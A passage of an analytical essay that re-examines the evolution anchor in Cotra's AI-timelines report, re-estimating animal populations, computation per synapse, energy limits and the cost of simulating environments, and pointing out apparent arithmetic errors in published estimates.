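Cotra took her range for the nematode population, 10^20 to 10^22, from a blog post. Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There?* gives the same range and calls the numbers "my own amateur estimates". Ecologists had published a much better estimate by the time Cotra wrote her report.

*Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain 4.4×10^20 nematodes, give or take 15%. The estimate comes from a statistical model trained on microscope counts of nematodes in 6,759 soil samples. The model used 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation to predict how many nematodes live in places nobody had sampled.

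The true uncertainty is larger than that. The model explained only 43% of the variation between sites in data held back from training, though local errors should partly average out across the planet. The known omissions mostly make the estimate too low. The samples exclude deeper soil and leaf litter, and the extraction methods sometimes recover fewer than half of the worms in a sample. So the bottom of Cotra's range is too low, and 10^21 is unlikely to be much more than twice the real number.

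### Counting the other animals

Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^19 is too high for insects but about right for all land arthropods (animals with jointed legs and a hard outer skeleton, including insects, spiders and crustaceans). *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) pooled about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and estimated that 10^19 arthropods live in soil, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are tiny and aren't insects. That leaves fewer than about 5×10^17 others, of which 5×10^16 are ants. Arthropods that live above ground add little to the total.

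If each had a fruit fly's brain, 5×10^17 animals would have 5×10^22 neurons in total, a twentieth of Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects. Mites and springtails would add some, though their brains are presumably much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom's total of 10^25 neurons for all animals therefore looks too high, unless marine animals make up the difference.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each group of living things contains. Animals contain about 2 billion tonnes. Marine arthropods, such as krill and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, account for about half of this and fish for about a third. Nematodes, despite their numbers, account for about 1%.

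To get from weight to numbers, you need to know how big the animals are. Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues (2023), in *The sizes of life*, compiled body sizes for the same groups. Dividing each group's total carbon by its median body size gives these rough counts:

- 8×10^19 marine nematodes, which brings the total for nematodes on land and at sea to about 5×10^20
- 1.3×10^20 marine arthropods
- 10^15 fish

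This method is crude because the divisor should be the mean size of an individual. For land arthropods, the same division gives 10^18, a tenth of the count by Rosenberg and colleagues, so the marine figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Reducing Suffering guesses that there are only about 10^18 copepods. If that were the number of all marine arthropods, each would contain about a milligram of carbon on average, well over a hundred times the median in Tekwa's data. Either the guess is too low or larger crustaceans account for nearly all the weight.

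### Computation per brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the same tasks as a human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The most common one multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal crosses each one and by an assumed amount of computation per signal. Another estimates the computation needed to match a part of the nervous system whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales that figure up to the whole brain.

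Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. These are judgements about what would be sufficient, which he compares to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use fewer.

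Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode is a much quicker guess, and it is hard to check. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since 1986, but, as Carlsmith notes, nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Such a simulation would at least show how much computation is enough to reproduce the worm's behavior.

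The nematode and human figures are inconsistent per neuron. The estimates give each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons about 350 times as much computation as a worm neuron. Giving worm neurons the human rate would raise the nematodes' contribution to the evolutionary total by the same factor.

Counting synapses instead removes most of that difference. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses by most estimates, which gives 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse, compared with about 1.3 for the worm.

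Synapses are probably the better unit here. In an artificial neural network, nearly all the arithmetic goes into the connections, and most estimates for the brain start from signals crossing synapses. If a lot of important computation happens inside each neuron, the figure for the worm should be higher.

### Do nematodes do most of the computing?

The fruit fly's brain can be used to test Cotra's decision to count only nematodes. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At the nematode's rate per synapse, one fly performs about 7×10^7 FLOP/s. If there were 10^19 insects with brains like this, they would perform 7×10^26 FLOP/s, 70 times Cotra's figure for all nervous systems.

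With the corrected number of animals, 5×10^17, the result falls to 3×10^25 FLOP/s, or three times her figure. But most insects have smaller brains than a fruit fly. If a typical one has 3,000 neurons, each with as many synapses as a fly's, then all 5×10^17 together perform only 7×10^23 FLOP/s, much less than the nematodes.

Ants alone may do about as much computing as all the nematodes on Earth. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, so on the same assumptions it performs about 10^8 FLOP/s, and 5×10^16 ants perform about 6×10^24 FLOP/s. The 5×10^20 nematodes perform 5×10^24 FLOP/s. However, the number of ants could be a fifth of this estimate or nearly twice as high.

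For most other groups there is no good synapse count. It's still possible to work out how much computation each animal would have to do for its group to match the nematodes:

| Group | Number alive | FLOP/s per animal to match nematodes |
|---|---|---|
| Marine arthropods | 1.3×10^20 | 4×10^4 |
| Soil mites and springtails | 10^19 | 5×10^5 |
| Ants | 5×10^16 | 10^8 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 5×10^9 |

Marine arthropods would match nematodes in total computation if each did only four times as much as a nematode. That corresponds to about 30,000 synapses per animal, less than a thousandth of a fruit fly's. Copepods swim, hunt and avoid predators, so they are unlikely to have fewer. If the marine population estimate is even roughly right, small crustaceans probably do more computing in total than nematodes, and perhaps much more.

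The figure for fish is harder to judge. The table gives a fish 5×10^9 FLOP/s, which is 1/200,000 of the human figure, and 1/200,000 of a human brain weighs about 7 milligrams. The median fish in Tekwa's data contains 0.6 grams of carbon, which suggests a body weight of about 4 grams. A 7-milligram brain would be less than 0.2% of that weight, which seems realistic for a small fish.

Carbon mass also gives a rough check on the total. A soil nematode contains about 7×10^-8 grams of carbon, so at 10,000 FLOP/s it performs 1.4×10^11 FLOP/s per gram of carbon. A human contains about 8 kilograms of carbon, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the rate is 1.2×10^11 per gram. The two rates are presumably similar by coincidence, but if all 2 billion tonnes of animal carbon computed at about this rate, the total would be about 3×10^26 FLOP/s, or 30 times Cotra's figure.

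The figure of 3×10^26 is probably too high. Humans have unusually large brains for their size, and nearly a third of the cells in an adult *C. elegans* are neurons. Nervous tissue makes up much less of the body in corals, clams and most fish. It's better to treat the figure as a generous allowance for everything the other counts miss.

### How far back do the numbers go?

The date of the first neurons is known better than any other input. Steinmark reports in *What Was the First Animal to Evolve a Brain?* that animals with a front and a back evolved about 600 million years ago, and that the first brain-like cluster of neurons probably formed at the front end of a worm-like animal. Jellyfish have a network of neurons but no brain. If jellyfish and worms inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, neurons must be older than brains, so Cotra's figure of 600 million years is probably a little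 short.

The error hardly affects the total. Starting 800 million years ago would raise it by a third, and starting 540 million years ago, when animal fossils become abundant, would lower it by a tenth.

Past populations are less well known. Cotra gave no evidence for assuming that they were similar to today's, and little exists. Bar-On and colleagues describe the weight of animals before human influence as very difficult to estimate accurately, even though that means going back only about 50,000 years.

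Nematodes were probably once scarcer. Van den Hoogen's team found that soil characteristics, including the amount of organic carbon, affect nematode numbers more than climate does. Much of that carbon comes from plants, which didn't spread over the land until more than 100 million years after the first neurons, so today's soil populations can't have existed before then. Ants evolved much later still, so their modern numbers apply to only a small part of the period. The sea had animals from the start, but nobody has counted them either.

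Population fluctuations have a limited effect on the total because it depends on the average population over time. If there had been only a tenth as many animals as today for the first half of the period, the total would be 45% lower. It would be ten times lower only if animals had been scarce for nearly the whole history of nervous systems.

### Whose brains should count?

So far every animal has counted equally, whether or not it had anything to do with human evolution. A narrower count would include only the populations from which humans descend and exclude all nematodes, ants, copepods and octopuses.

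The narrower total would be far smaller, though nobody knows how large the ancestral populations were. If they averaged a billion individuals over 600 million years, each with a brain running at the 5×10^9 FLOP/s given for fish in the table, they would have performed about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

One argument for the narrow count is that nothing that happened in a nematode's nervous system after its ancestors split from ours could change the genes humans inherited.

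The narrow count relies on hindsight, because nobody could have picked out the human lineage 600 million years ago and simulated only that. If a company trains a hundred models because it doesn't know which will work, the computation used to find the good one includes training the other ninety-nine. Other species also helped make bigger brains worth having, as predators, prey and competitors. A rerun of evolution would need something to fill those roles, although not necessarily every soil worm.

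The broad count is the right choice for an upper bound, because leaving out animals that turned out to matter would make the bound too low. An intermediate count is probably better for estimating how much search was needed, perhaps one that includes only groups that might plausibly have produced high intelligence.

Cotra's total does consist mostly of worms, as critics complain, but leaving them out might not lower it much. If fish do match the nematodes, 500 million years of vertebrates at modern population levels comes to nearly 10^41 FLOP.

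### Low, middle and high totals

Since synapses seem to be the best unit, the total can be written as:

Total FLOP = synapses alive today × FLOP/s per synapse × average past population relative to today × seconds elapsed

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses alive today | 3×10^24 | 2×10^25 | 2×10^26 |
| FLOP/s per synapse | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |
| Past population relative to today | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
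| Seconds since the first neurons | 1.7×10^16 | 1.9×10^16 | 2.5×10^16 |
| Total (FLOP) | 5×10^38 | 10^42 | 5×10^45 |

The low estimate of the number of synapses includes only the topsoil nematodes that van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated. The middle estimate includes all nematodes and ants, plus mites, springtails and marine arthropods at an assumed 100,000 synapses each, which is 13 times as many as a nematode has and 1/500 as many as a fruit fly has. The high estimate assumes every animal has as many synapses per gram as a nematode.

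The rates per synapse come from dividing Carlsmith's 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s by the 3×10^14 synapses in a human brain. The range for past populations is a guess. Ahuja and Schmidt object that some bounds on the anchor's inputs are arbitrary, and their objection applies to this range.

The middle total is ten times Cotra's, mainly because of the marine arthropods and a slightly higher rate per synapse. The low and high totals require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 10^40 to 10^44 FLOP, which includes her figure.

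Of the uncertain figures, the amount of computation per synapse affects the total most, by a factor of 100 in either direction. The number of synapses changes it by a factor of six to ten, past populations by a factor of three, and the date by at most a third. Counting only human ancestors would have a larger effect than any of these, lowering the middle total by about seven orders of magnitude, but that is a choice about what to measure, which more accurate counts could not settle.

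However, better neuroscience would change the lifetime anchor as well as the evolution anchor. Both start from an estimate of the brain's speed, so a higher rate per synapse would raise both by the same factor. On the middle figures, evolution used about 10^18 times as much computation as one human brain performs in its first 32 years, and this ratio doesn't depend on the rate per synapse. Estimating it more precisely would require better counts of small animals, particularly in the sea.

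## Can the Earth's energy supply set a limit on the total?

Nervous systems run on food, and nearly all food energy comes from sunlight. We can therefore estimate how much computation the sunlight could have powered without counting small sea animals, which is hard. Ahuja and Schmidt found this approach more convincing as an upper bound than Cotra's count, because the Earth's energy budget is fairly certain. The main difficulty is converting joules into FLOP.

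### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that erasing a bit of information must release as heat. Erasing a bit means resetting it to, say, 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is about 3×10^-21 joules.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because two numbers go in and only one comes out. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* assumes about 10 erasures for each FLOP on 8-bit numbers, which gives a ceiling of 3×10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. At the ceiling, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take about 3×10^21 joules. That is less than seven years of humanity's energy use at the 2021 rate of 5×10^20 joules a year, given in Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy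 Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. At the efficiency of current chips, it would take 20 million years of energy use at the same rate.

The limit does not apply to a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards. It erases nothing, so it could in principle use less energy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), there is also some dispute about the limit itself, and whether its assumptions hold in the real world is a subtle question.

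### Erdil's calculation

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, treated the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4×10^24 joules a year. This is about how much sunlight it absorbs, and it radiates nearly the same amount back into space as heat.
2. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3×10^-23 joules. The budget would cover about 10^47 erasures a year.
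3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which makes each erasure 100 times more expensive. This lowers the figure by two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which lowers it by another two or three.
5. Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Erdil took off four or five orders of magnitude for this.
6. Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution, so he took off two or three more.

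The corrections lower the figure by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chose 10^36, towards the upper end. Over a billion years, that comes to 10^45 FLOP, or 10,000 times Cotra's total.

Only the first three steps are physics. They allow about 10^54 erasures in a billion years, too many to set a useful limit. The other three steps are judgements, though the fourth is easy to compare with other estimates. *AI Timelines on the Precipice*, a forum post, counts 409 logical operations in a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. That falls inside Erdil's range, while Forethought's figure of 10 erasures falls well below it. Part of the difference comes from the precision of the numbers, and part from whether you count every operation in the circuit or only the information that must be lost.

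The human brain offers a check on the fourth and fifth steps together. One method in Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving uses the Landauer limit to cap the brain's computation. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that this calculation was a very reasonable loose upper bound. Carlsmith's best guess for what the brain needs is 10^15 FLOP/s, which is seven orders of magnitude lower. That gap is within the range of Erdil's two corrections, which add up to between six and eight orders of magnitude.

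Erdil's total of 10^45 is what you would get if between 0.1% and 1% of the energy the Earth absorbs had gone to brains about as efficient as ours. This makes the total look very generous, which is appropriate for an upper bound.

### Ahuja and Schmidt's lower figures

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter bound, so they replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. One version of their estimate divides the brain's power use by the computation it performs, and the other divides the whole body's power use by the same computation. They reasoned that a human gets more computation from each joule than the Earth gets from the average joule of sunlight, since most sunlight just warms the air, land and sea. Their upper bounds were about 6×10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2×10^40 using the body, both slightly below Cotra's total.

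These figures are far too low for the method described. About 1.73×10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, or 5.5×10^33 joules in a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight would power about 3×10^47 FLOP, over four million times the stated upper bound. Counting only the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would lower the total to 2×10^47 FLOP.

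Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, correctly gives the formula as the energy in the system divided by the energy per FLOP. The gap is most likely because somebody multiplied watts by years. A watt is one joule per second, so the time has to be in seconds, and a year has about 32 million seconds.

The clearest sign of this is the paper's Landauer limit result. Dividing the sunlight reaching the Earth by the limit at 20°C gives 6.19×10^37 erasures per second. The paper's upper bound is 6.19×10^46, exactly a billion times as much. It seems to multiply the rate per second by the number of years, a billion, when it should multiply by the number of seconds in that time, 3.2×10^16.

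The same mistake accounts for the other estimates. Their best guesses match a calculation in which 1% of the sunlight powers brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s, using 20 watts for the brain or 2,000 kilocalories a day for the body. Their upper bounds match 70% of the sunlight, a brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s, and either 20 watts or 1,500 kilocalories a day. Other inputs could give the same answers, so this is a reconstruction, but it reproduces all four published numbers to three digits. Here is what happens to them when the time is in seconds:

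| Estimate | As published (FLOP) | With years converted to seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, best guess | 8.67×10^37 | 3×10^45 |
| Body, best guess | 1.79×10^37 | 6×10^44 |
| Brain, upper bound | 6.07×10^40 | 2×10^48 |
| Body, upper bound | 1.67×10^40 | 5×10^47 |

If the reconstruction is right, the corrected best guesses agree with Erdil's 10^45. This is expected, because both methods amount to giving about 1% of the Earth's energy to human-like brains. But the corrected guesses would remove the reason for thinking the energy budget limits the total to less than Cotra's estimate.

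Ahuja and Schmidt's text gives 1.79×10^40 as a "best guess" for an upper bound, but their table gives 1.79×10^37 as the best guess for the body method, a thousand times less, and 1.67×10^40 as its upper bound. The matching digits suggest a slip or a leftover from an earlier version. They labeled the published summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and neither number is reliable until the calculation is redone.

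### How much computation could the food supply support?

Most sunlight never enters a living thing, so food energy gives a tighter limit. The estimate in this part is an original calculation from published inputs and two guesses, not a published result.

Photosynthesis captures about 3×10^21 joules a year, according to Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts the productivity of the sea at about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and that of land plants at almost exactly the same. Sugar contains about 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so the 100 billion tonnes would hold about 4×10^21 joules, which supports Winfield's estimate.

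Some of this energy goes to animals, but it's hard to say how much. Plants burn some themselves, and microbes and fungi consume much of the rest. Animals could use at most 100% of this energy. Predators don't raise that limit, because they live on energy that their prey got from plants and hadn't yet burned.

Nervous tissue uses only part of the energy that animals consume. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, although it is only about a fiftieth of the body's weight, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks what's the benefit of a brain*. David Wolpert, a physicist there, calls this share "off-the-charts", so 20% is a safe ceiling for animals in general.

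| Input | Ceiling | Illustrative guess |
|---|---|---|
| Energy captured by photosynthesis (joules a year) | 3×10^21 | 3×10^21 |
| Share used by animals | 100% | 10% |
| Share of that used by nervous tissue | 20% | 2% |
| FLOP per joule of brain energy | 5×10^13 | 5×10^13 |
| Years since the first neurons | 6×10^8 | 6×10^8 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2×10^43 | 2×10^41 |

The ceiling is a fiftieth of Erdil's total and 200 times Cotra's. The illustrative guess is close to Cotra's figure, but the match means little because slightly different guesses would change the result by a factor of ten. The ceiling is more useful, and it would be lower still if life captured less energy in the past, as it probably did before plants spread over the land.

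Like the synapse counts, this check depends on Carlsmith's figure for the human brain, but it doesn't depend on the number of animals. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the ceiling rises to 2×10^45. This is still below the highest total from counting synapses, 5×10^45, which also assumed 10^17 FLOP/s. There would not have been enough food to power that many synapses unless other animals' brains get considerably more computation out of each joule than ours do.

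Food also limits how many nematodes could exist, which provides a check on Cotra's figure of 10^21. Winfield puts the energy use of a one-milligram organism at 0.004 joules an hour. Energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of body mass (Kleiber's law), so a half-microgram nematode would need about 4×10^-9 watts. 10^21 of them would use about 4% of the energy that photosynthesis captures, which is a lot for one group of worms but possible.

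Winfield estimated how much energy artificial evolution might take, to challenge the idea that it would soon produce human-level AI. His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, 5.7×10^30 joules. If all of it had powered human-like brains, the total would be 3×10^44 FLOP, still less than Erdil's total. This is because photosynthesis captures less than 0.1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so even Erdil's largest correction for unused energy was slightly too small.

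For a lower bound, Winfield counted only the direct ancestors of humans, from single cells to hominids, with guessed populations of 1,000 for hominids and primates and 10,000 for earlier vertebrates. He got about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), but multiplying his inputs gives about 800 exajoules. At the human body's rate of 10^13 FLOP per joule, 800 exajoules would support about 10^34 FLOP. That is a tenth of the earlier estimate for ancestral populations, which assumed many more ancestors.

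### Computation outside neurons

Erdil's approach isn't specific to neurons, so it can also cover any computation that other cells do. Cells copy DNA, respond to chemicals and switch genes on and off. If any of that counts as computation, organisms without brains might do far more of it than animals do.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) describes life as a giant parallel computer that stores information in DNA and processes it by transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. It estimates that living things contain about 5×10^37 bases, or letters, of DNA. If cells transcribed all of it at 30 bases per second, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second. If each operation counted as one FLOP, that rate would be 14 orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure for all nervous systems.

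Landenmark and colleagues knew that cells never transcribe all their DNA at once, and they said that nobody could reliably estimate the real share, but the Earth's energy supply limits it. Even if each base took only the energy needed to erase one bit at the Landauer limit, transcribing all DNA at once would take over 30 times the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Real cells spend about 10^-19 joules on each base of RNA. If all the energy from photosynthesis went into transcription, cells could transcribe about 10^33 bases per second, which is a millionth of the published figure but still 100 million times Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s.

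But the DNA-based estimate probably has little to do with intelligence. Plants hold about two-thirds of the DNA it counts, and animals hold less than 1%, so the estimate isn't a good guide to what it takes to produce a brain.

*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) gives a still larger number. Kurian starts with neurons, assuming that brains hold 1% of the 2 billion tonnes of animal carbon and that each neuron contains a nanogram of carbon and performs 1,000 operations per second. That comes to about 10^25 operations per second, the same as Cotra's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because Kurian counts less than a tenth as many neurons as Cotra's nematodes would have and assigns each one about 30 times as much computation.

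He then conjectures that protein fibres inside cells also process information, through quantum effects that his group has observed when ultraviolet light excites the fibres. On that assumption, all organisms whose cells have a nucleus could together perform 10^41 operations per second, and up to 10^60 in the history of the Earth. Erasing one bit per operation would take more than 2,000 times the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so nearly all of these operations would have to be reversible. Observing the quantum effects also doesn't show that cells use them to compute.

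### Why a joule has no fixed value in FLOP

Kurian's two figures for the living world differ by 16 orders of magnitude because they are based on different definitions of an operation, as was the case with Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models. Better measurements of energy wouldn't narrow the gap, since a cell uses the same energy whichever definition you choose.

A computer's designers decided which voltages stand for 0 and 1 and which changes count as an addition, so anyone can look up how many FLOP the chip performs. Nobody designed a nervous system, and biologists are still working out which parts of its activity matter for behaviour. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said we are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it reasonable to use Landauer's principle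 to set an upper limit on how many bits the brain erases, but suggested in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that FLOP/s might be the wrong unit for the work the brain does.

The best way around this is Carlsmith's approach of asking what a machine would need in order to do the same tasks. This works for brains because we have some idea of what they are for, but it doesn't work for a leaf decaying or a species going extinct. Ahuja and Schmidt weren't sure whether such events count as information processing.

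The Earth's energy supply limits the evolutionary total only once we decide which natural processes to count and assume how efficiently they computed. If animals' nervous systems were about as efficient as ours, their food supply could have powered at most about 10^43 FLOP. This limit applies to the computation animals did, and a computer might need far more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself used.

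## What would a rerun of evolution have to compute besides brains?

On Earth, light, smells, gravity and prey were physically present, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that evolution had access to this realistic world "for free". A literal rerun on a computer would have to calculate at least some of it, and Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP doesn't include that computation.

Sempere made this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, using DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. Training AlphaGo involves running a neural network and also keeping track of the board, because the network needs a position as input to choose a move. Updating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet would take far more. Sempere thought the error could be "many, many orders of magnitude", though he couldn't say how many.

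Simulating only what reaches each animal's senses would take less computation, since that is a tiny part of what happens in the world. But Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, pointed out that you have to work out what is around an animal before you can work out what it would see or smell.

Jennifer Lin made a broader version of the objection in *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* (2022). Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the three things she thinks a rerun needs:

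1. A complex environment that resembles the Earth over the course of evolution.
2. A space of possible brain designs for the search to explore, broad enough to include the designs that evolution tried.
3. Bodies, or at least sense organs and muscles, that connect the brains to the environment so that selection can act on them.

Lin didn't expect simulation technology to hold up progress in AI, given how good virtual reality had become, but she thought running the environment could take a significant fraction of the total computation. An environment that took half of the total would only double Cotra's figure.

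### Published costs of a simulated world

Sempere suggested two reference points. At the low end, the video game Minecraft simulates a world made of blocks on a home computer capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end, a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate performs 6×10^16 FLOP/s.

Ahuja and Schmidt converted such speeds into total computation over a billion years. For the atmosphere, they used an older model that ran on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1×10^13 FLOP/s. By their count, the total would be 5×10^27 FLOP for the Minecraft computer and 4×10^29 for the Earth Simulator. They counted a billion years as 10^16 seconds, but the correct figure is 3.2×10^16, which raises the totals to about 1.6×10^28 and 1.3×10^30. Sempere's newer supercomputer would perform 2×10^33 FLOP in that time, still a tiny addition to 10^41.

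The atmosphere figure is too high, because a simulation can run faster than the events it simulates. The Earth Simulator needed about 25 minutes and 4×10^16 FLOP to compute one day of weather. At that rate, a billion years of weather would take only about 10^28 FLOP.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the pseudonymous Meandering Moose, takes the opposite extreme and argues that there is no reason to single out neurons. Counting the brain's computation makes sense for a growing child, because that computation directly makes the brain more capable. Evolution, however, changes DNA. What an animal's brain computes affects the next generation only through the animal's survival and reproduction, and the same is true of its heart, its digestion and the weather.

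The post therefore proposes simulating evolution at the level of molecules. It assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. These inputs multiply to 10^60 FLOP, which is 10^19 times Cotra's estimate, but the post gives 10^70. Ahuja and Schmidt treat this as a probable typo. However, the post also describes its result as about 10^30 times Cotra's, which fits 10^70, so the error was probably in the arithmetic.

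Even 10^60 FLOP is far too low for a simulation of every atom. The inputs imply 10^44 atoms, roughly the number in the atmosphere, and the oceans contain about a thousand times more. Ahuja and Schmidt add that 1 FLOP per second per atom can't be enough, because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. Chemists usually simulate molecules in time steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. Updating all 10^44 atoms that often would raise the total to at least 10^75 FLOP.

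A rerun of evolution may not need to include animals' atoms, even though the post is right that selection acts on whole animals. A program could replace digestion with a rule for how much energy each meal provides. This shortcut would be harmless if selection still favoured the same kinds of brain, which seems plausible for digestion.

### One world, many animals

The low figures look reassuring only because each covers the computation for a single world. A home computer runs Minecraft for one player, whereas Cotra's total assumes 10^21 animals alive at once. If those animals shared one such computer, each would get one operation about every 60 years. Even the newer weather supercomputer would give each animal only one operation every four or five hours, which is too slow for a world in which animals could find food.

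If every nematode instead had its own Minecraft computer, the computers would together perform 5×10^32 FLOP/s, 50 million times Cotra's figure for all nervous systems. Over 10^16 seconds, they would perform 5×10^48 FLOP.

It's more useful to compare the environment with the brain it serves:

r = FLOP/s spent on an animal's surroundings and body ÷ FLOP/s spent on its brain

If r is the same for all animals, the total for the rerun is the evolutionary total multiplied by (1 + r). Features of the world that many animals share, such as climate and terrain, add little to r because the computer simulates them only once. Most of r comes from what differs for each animal, including how its body moves, what it touches and what it senses.

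Misha Yagudin proposed a test along these lines when he reviewed Sempere's post. If simulating the environment adds 10% to the computation, he considers the change within the model's precision. If it takes as much computation as the brains, that is "concerning"; ten times as much means the estimate is a mistake, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster. The test is a little strict at the lower end, because uncertainty about animal numbers and synapses already spreads the total over several orders of magnitude, so doubling it would hardly matter.

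A reader who replied to Sempere argued that r could be small. If brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, the simulation could spend another 4×10^24 on the environment without changing the total's order of magnitude. The Earth's surface covers 5×10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A 10-by-10-metre square would get about 10^12, comparable to a graphics card, and the reader thought this was probably enough to simulate physics in detail. A smaller planet with more habitable land would need less computation, and the simulation could use more of its computation in places where there were animals.

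Dividing the world like this has practical problems. Animals, water and air cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers have to keep exchanging information. The computer also has to store what happened in places it has stopped simulating, or those places will have changed inexplicably when an animal returns. The bigger problem is still the number of worms. With 10^21 of them, a square of that size would contain about 200 million, leaving only 4,000 FLOP/s for each.

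The reader acknowledged this. Giving every worm its own modest graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude, bringing the total to roughly 10^48 FLOP. But the reader didn't think worms mattered much, and preferred to allow one powerful graphics card for each human-sized creature. With ten billion such creatures, each could have about 5×10^14 FLOP/s, enough to generate nearly photorealistic surroundings in real time.

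These proposals give very different values of r depending on the animal. The fish and ant figures below come from the earlier comparison of animal populations, and are the amounts of computation at which those groups would match all nematodes.

| Computation for each animal's environment | Nematode (10^4 FLOP/s) | Ant (10^8 FLOP/s) | Fish (5×10^9 FLOP/s) | Human (10^15 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
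| Equal share of the reader's budget (4×10^3 FLOP/s) | 0.4 | 0.00004 | 0.0000008 | Negligible |
| Minecraft computer (5×10^11 FLOP/s) | 5×10^7 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| Powerful graphics card (5×10^14 FLOP/s) | 5×10^10 | 5×10^6 | 10^5 | 0.5 |

Simulating the environment therefore adds relatively little computation for animals with big brains, but it could add a prohibitive amount for worms. This is a problem for Cotra's total, which consists of worms. A rerun that kept all of them could simulate only the crudest surroundings for each, perhaps a few chemical concentrations and a temperature, updated several times a second. That may be enough for a nematode, but nobody has shown that it is.

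Simulating only fish and their descendants, without the worms, would reduce the computation. If each fish needed a computer able to run Minecraft, r would be 100, and 500 million years of fish would take about 10^43 FLOP. That is within the range of 10^40 to 10^44 FLOP that already results from uncertainty about brains.

Smaller reruns with larger brains look better still. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives three examples:

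- 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals, described as a greatly accelerated version of recent history, would take 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP.
- 100,000 generations of a million individuals, covering the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, would take 10^35 to 10^39.
- A million generations of a billion individuals, covering the evolution of mammals, would take 10^39 to 10^43.

Dividing each range by the number of individuals gives 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per life. The lower end matches Cotra's figure for a human brain running for 32 years, so a graphics card for each individual would add only about half as much computation again. However, someone would have to supply the first generation. The rerun that needs the least computation starts with creatures that already have nearly human brains, and finding those brains accounts for most of the computation that the evolution anchor is meant to measure.

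Cotra did consider environments elsewhere in her report. She thought that running video games took about as much computation as running the AI systems that played them, which would make r about 1. She expected agents to grow without needing games that took much more computation, since even existing games left room for better play. If an agent needed intelligent rivals, it could play against copies of the same model. This argument is reasonable for large models, but it doesn't apply to a rerun in which most of the brains take less computation than a game engine.

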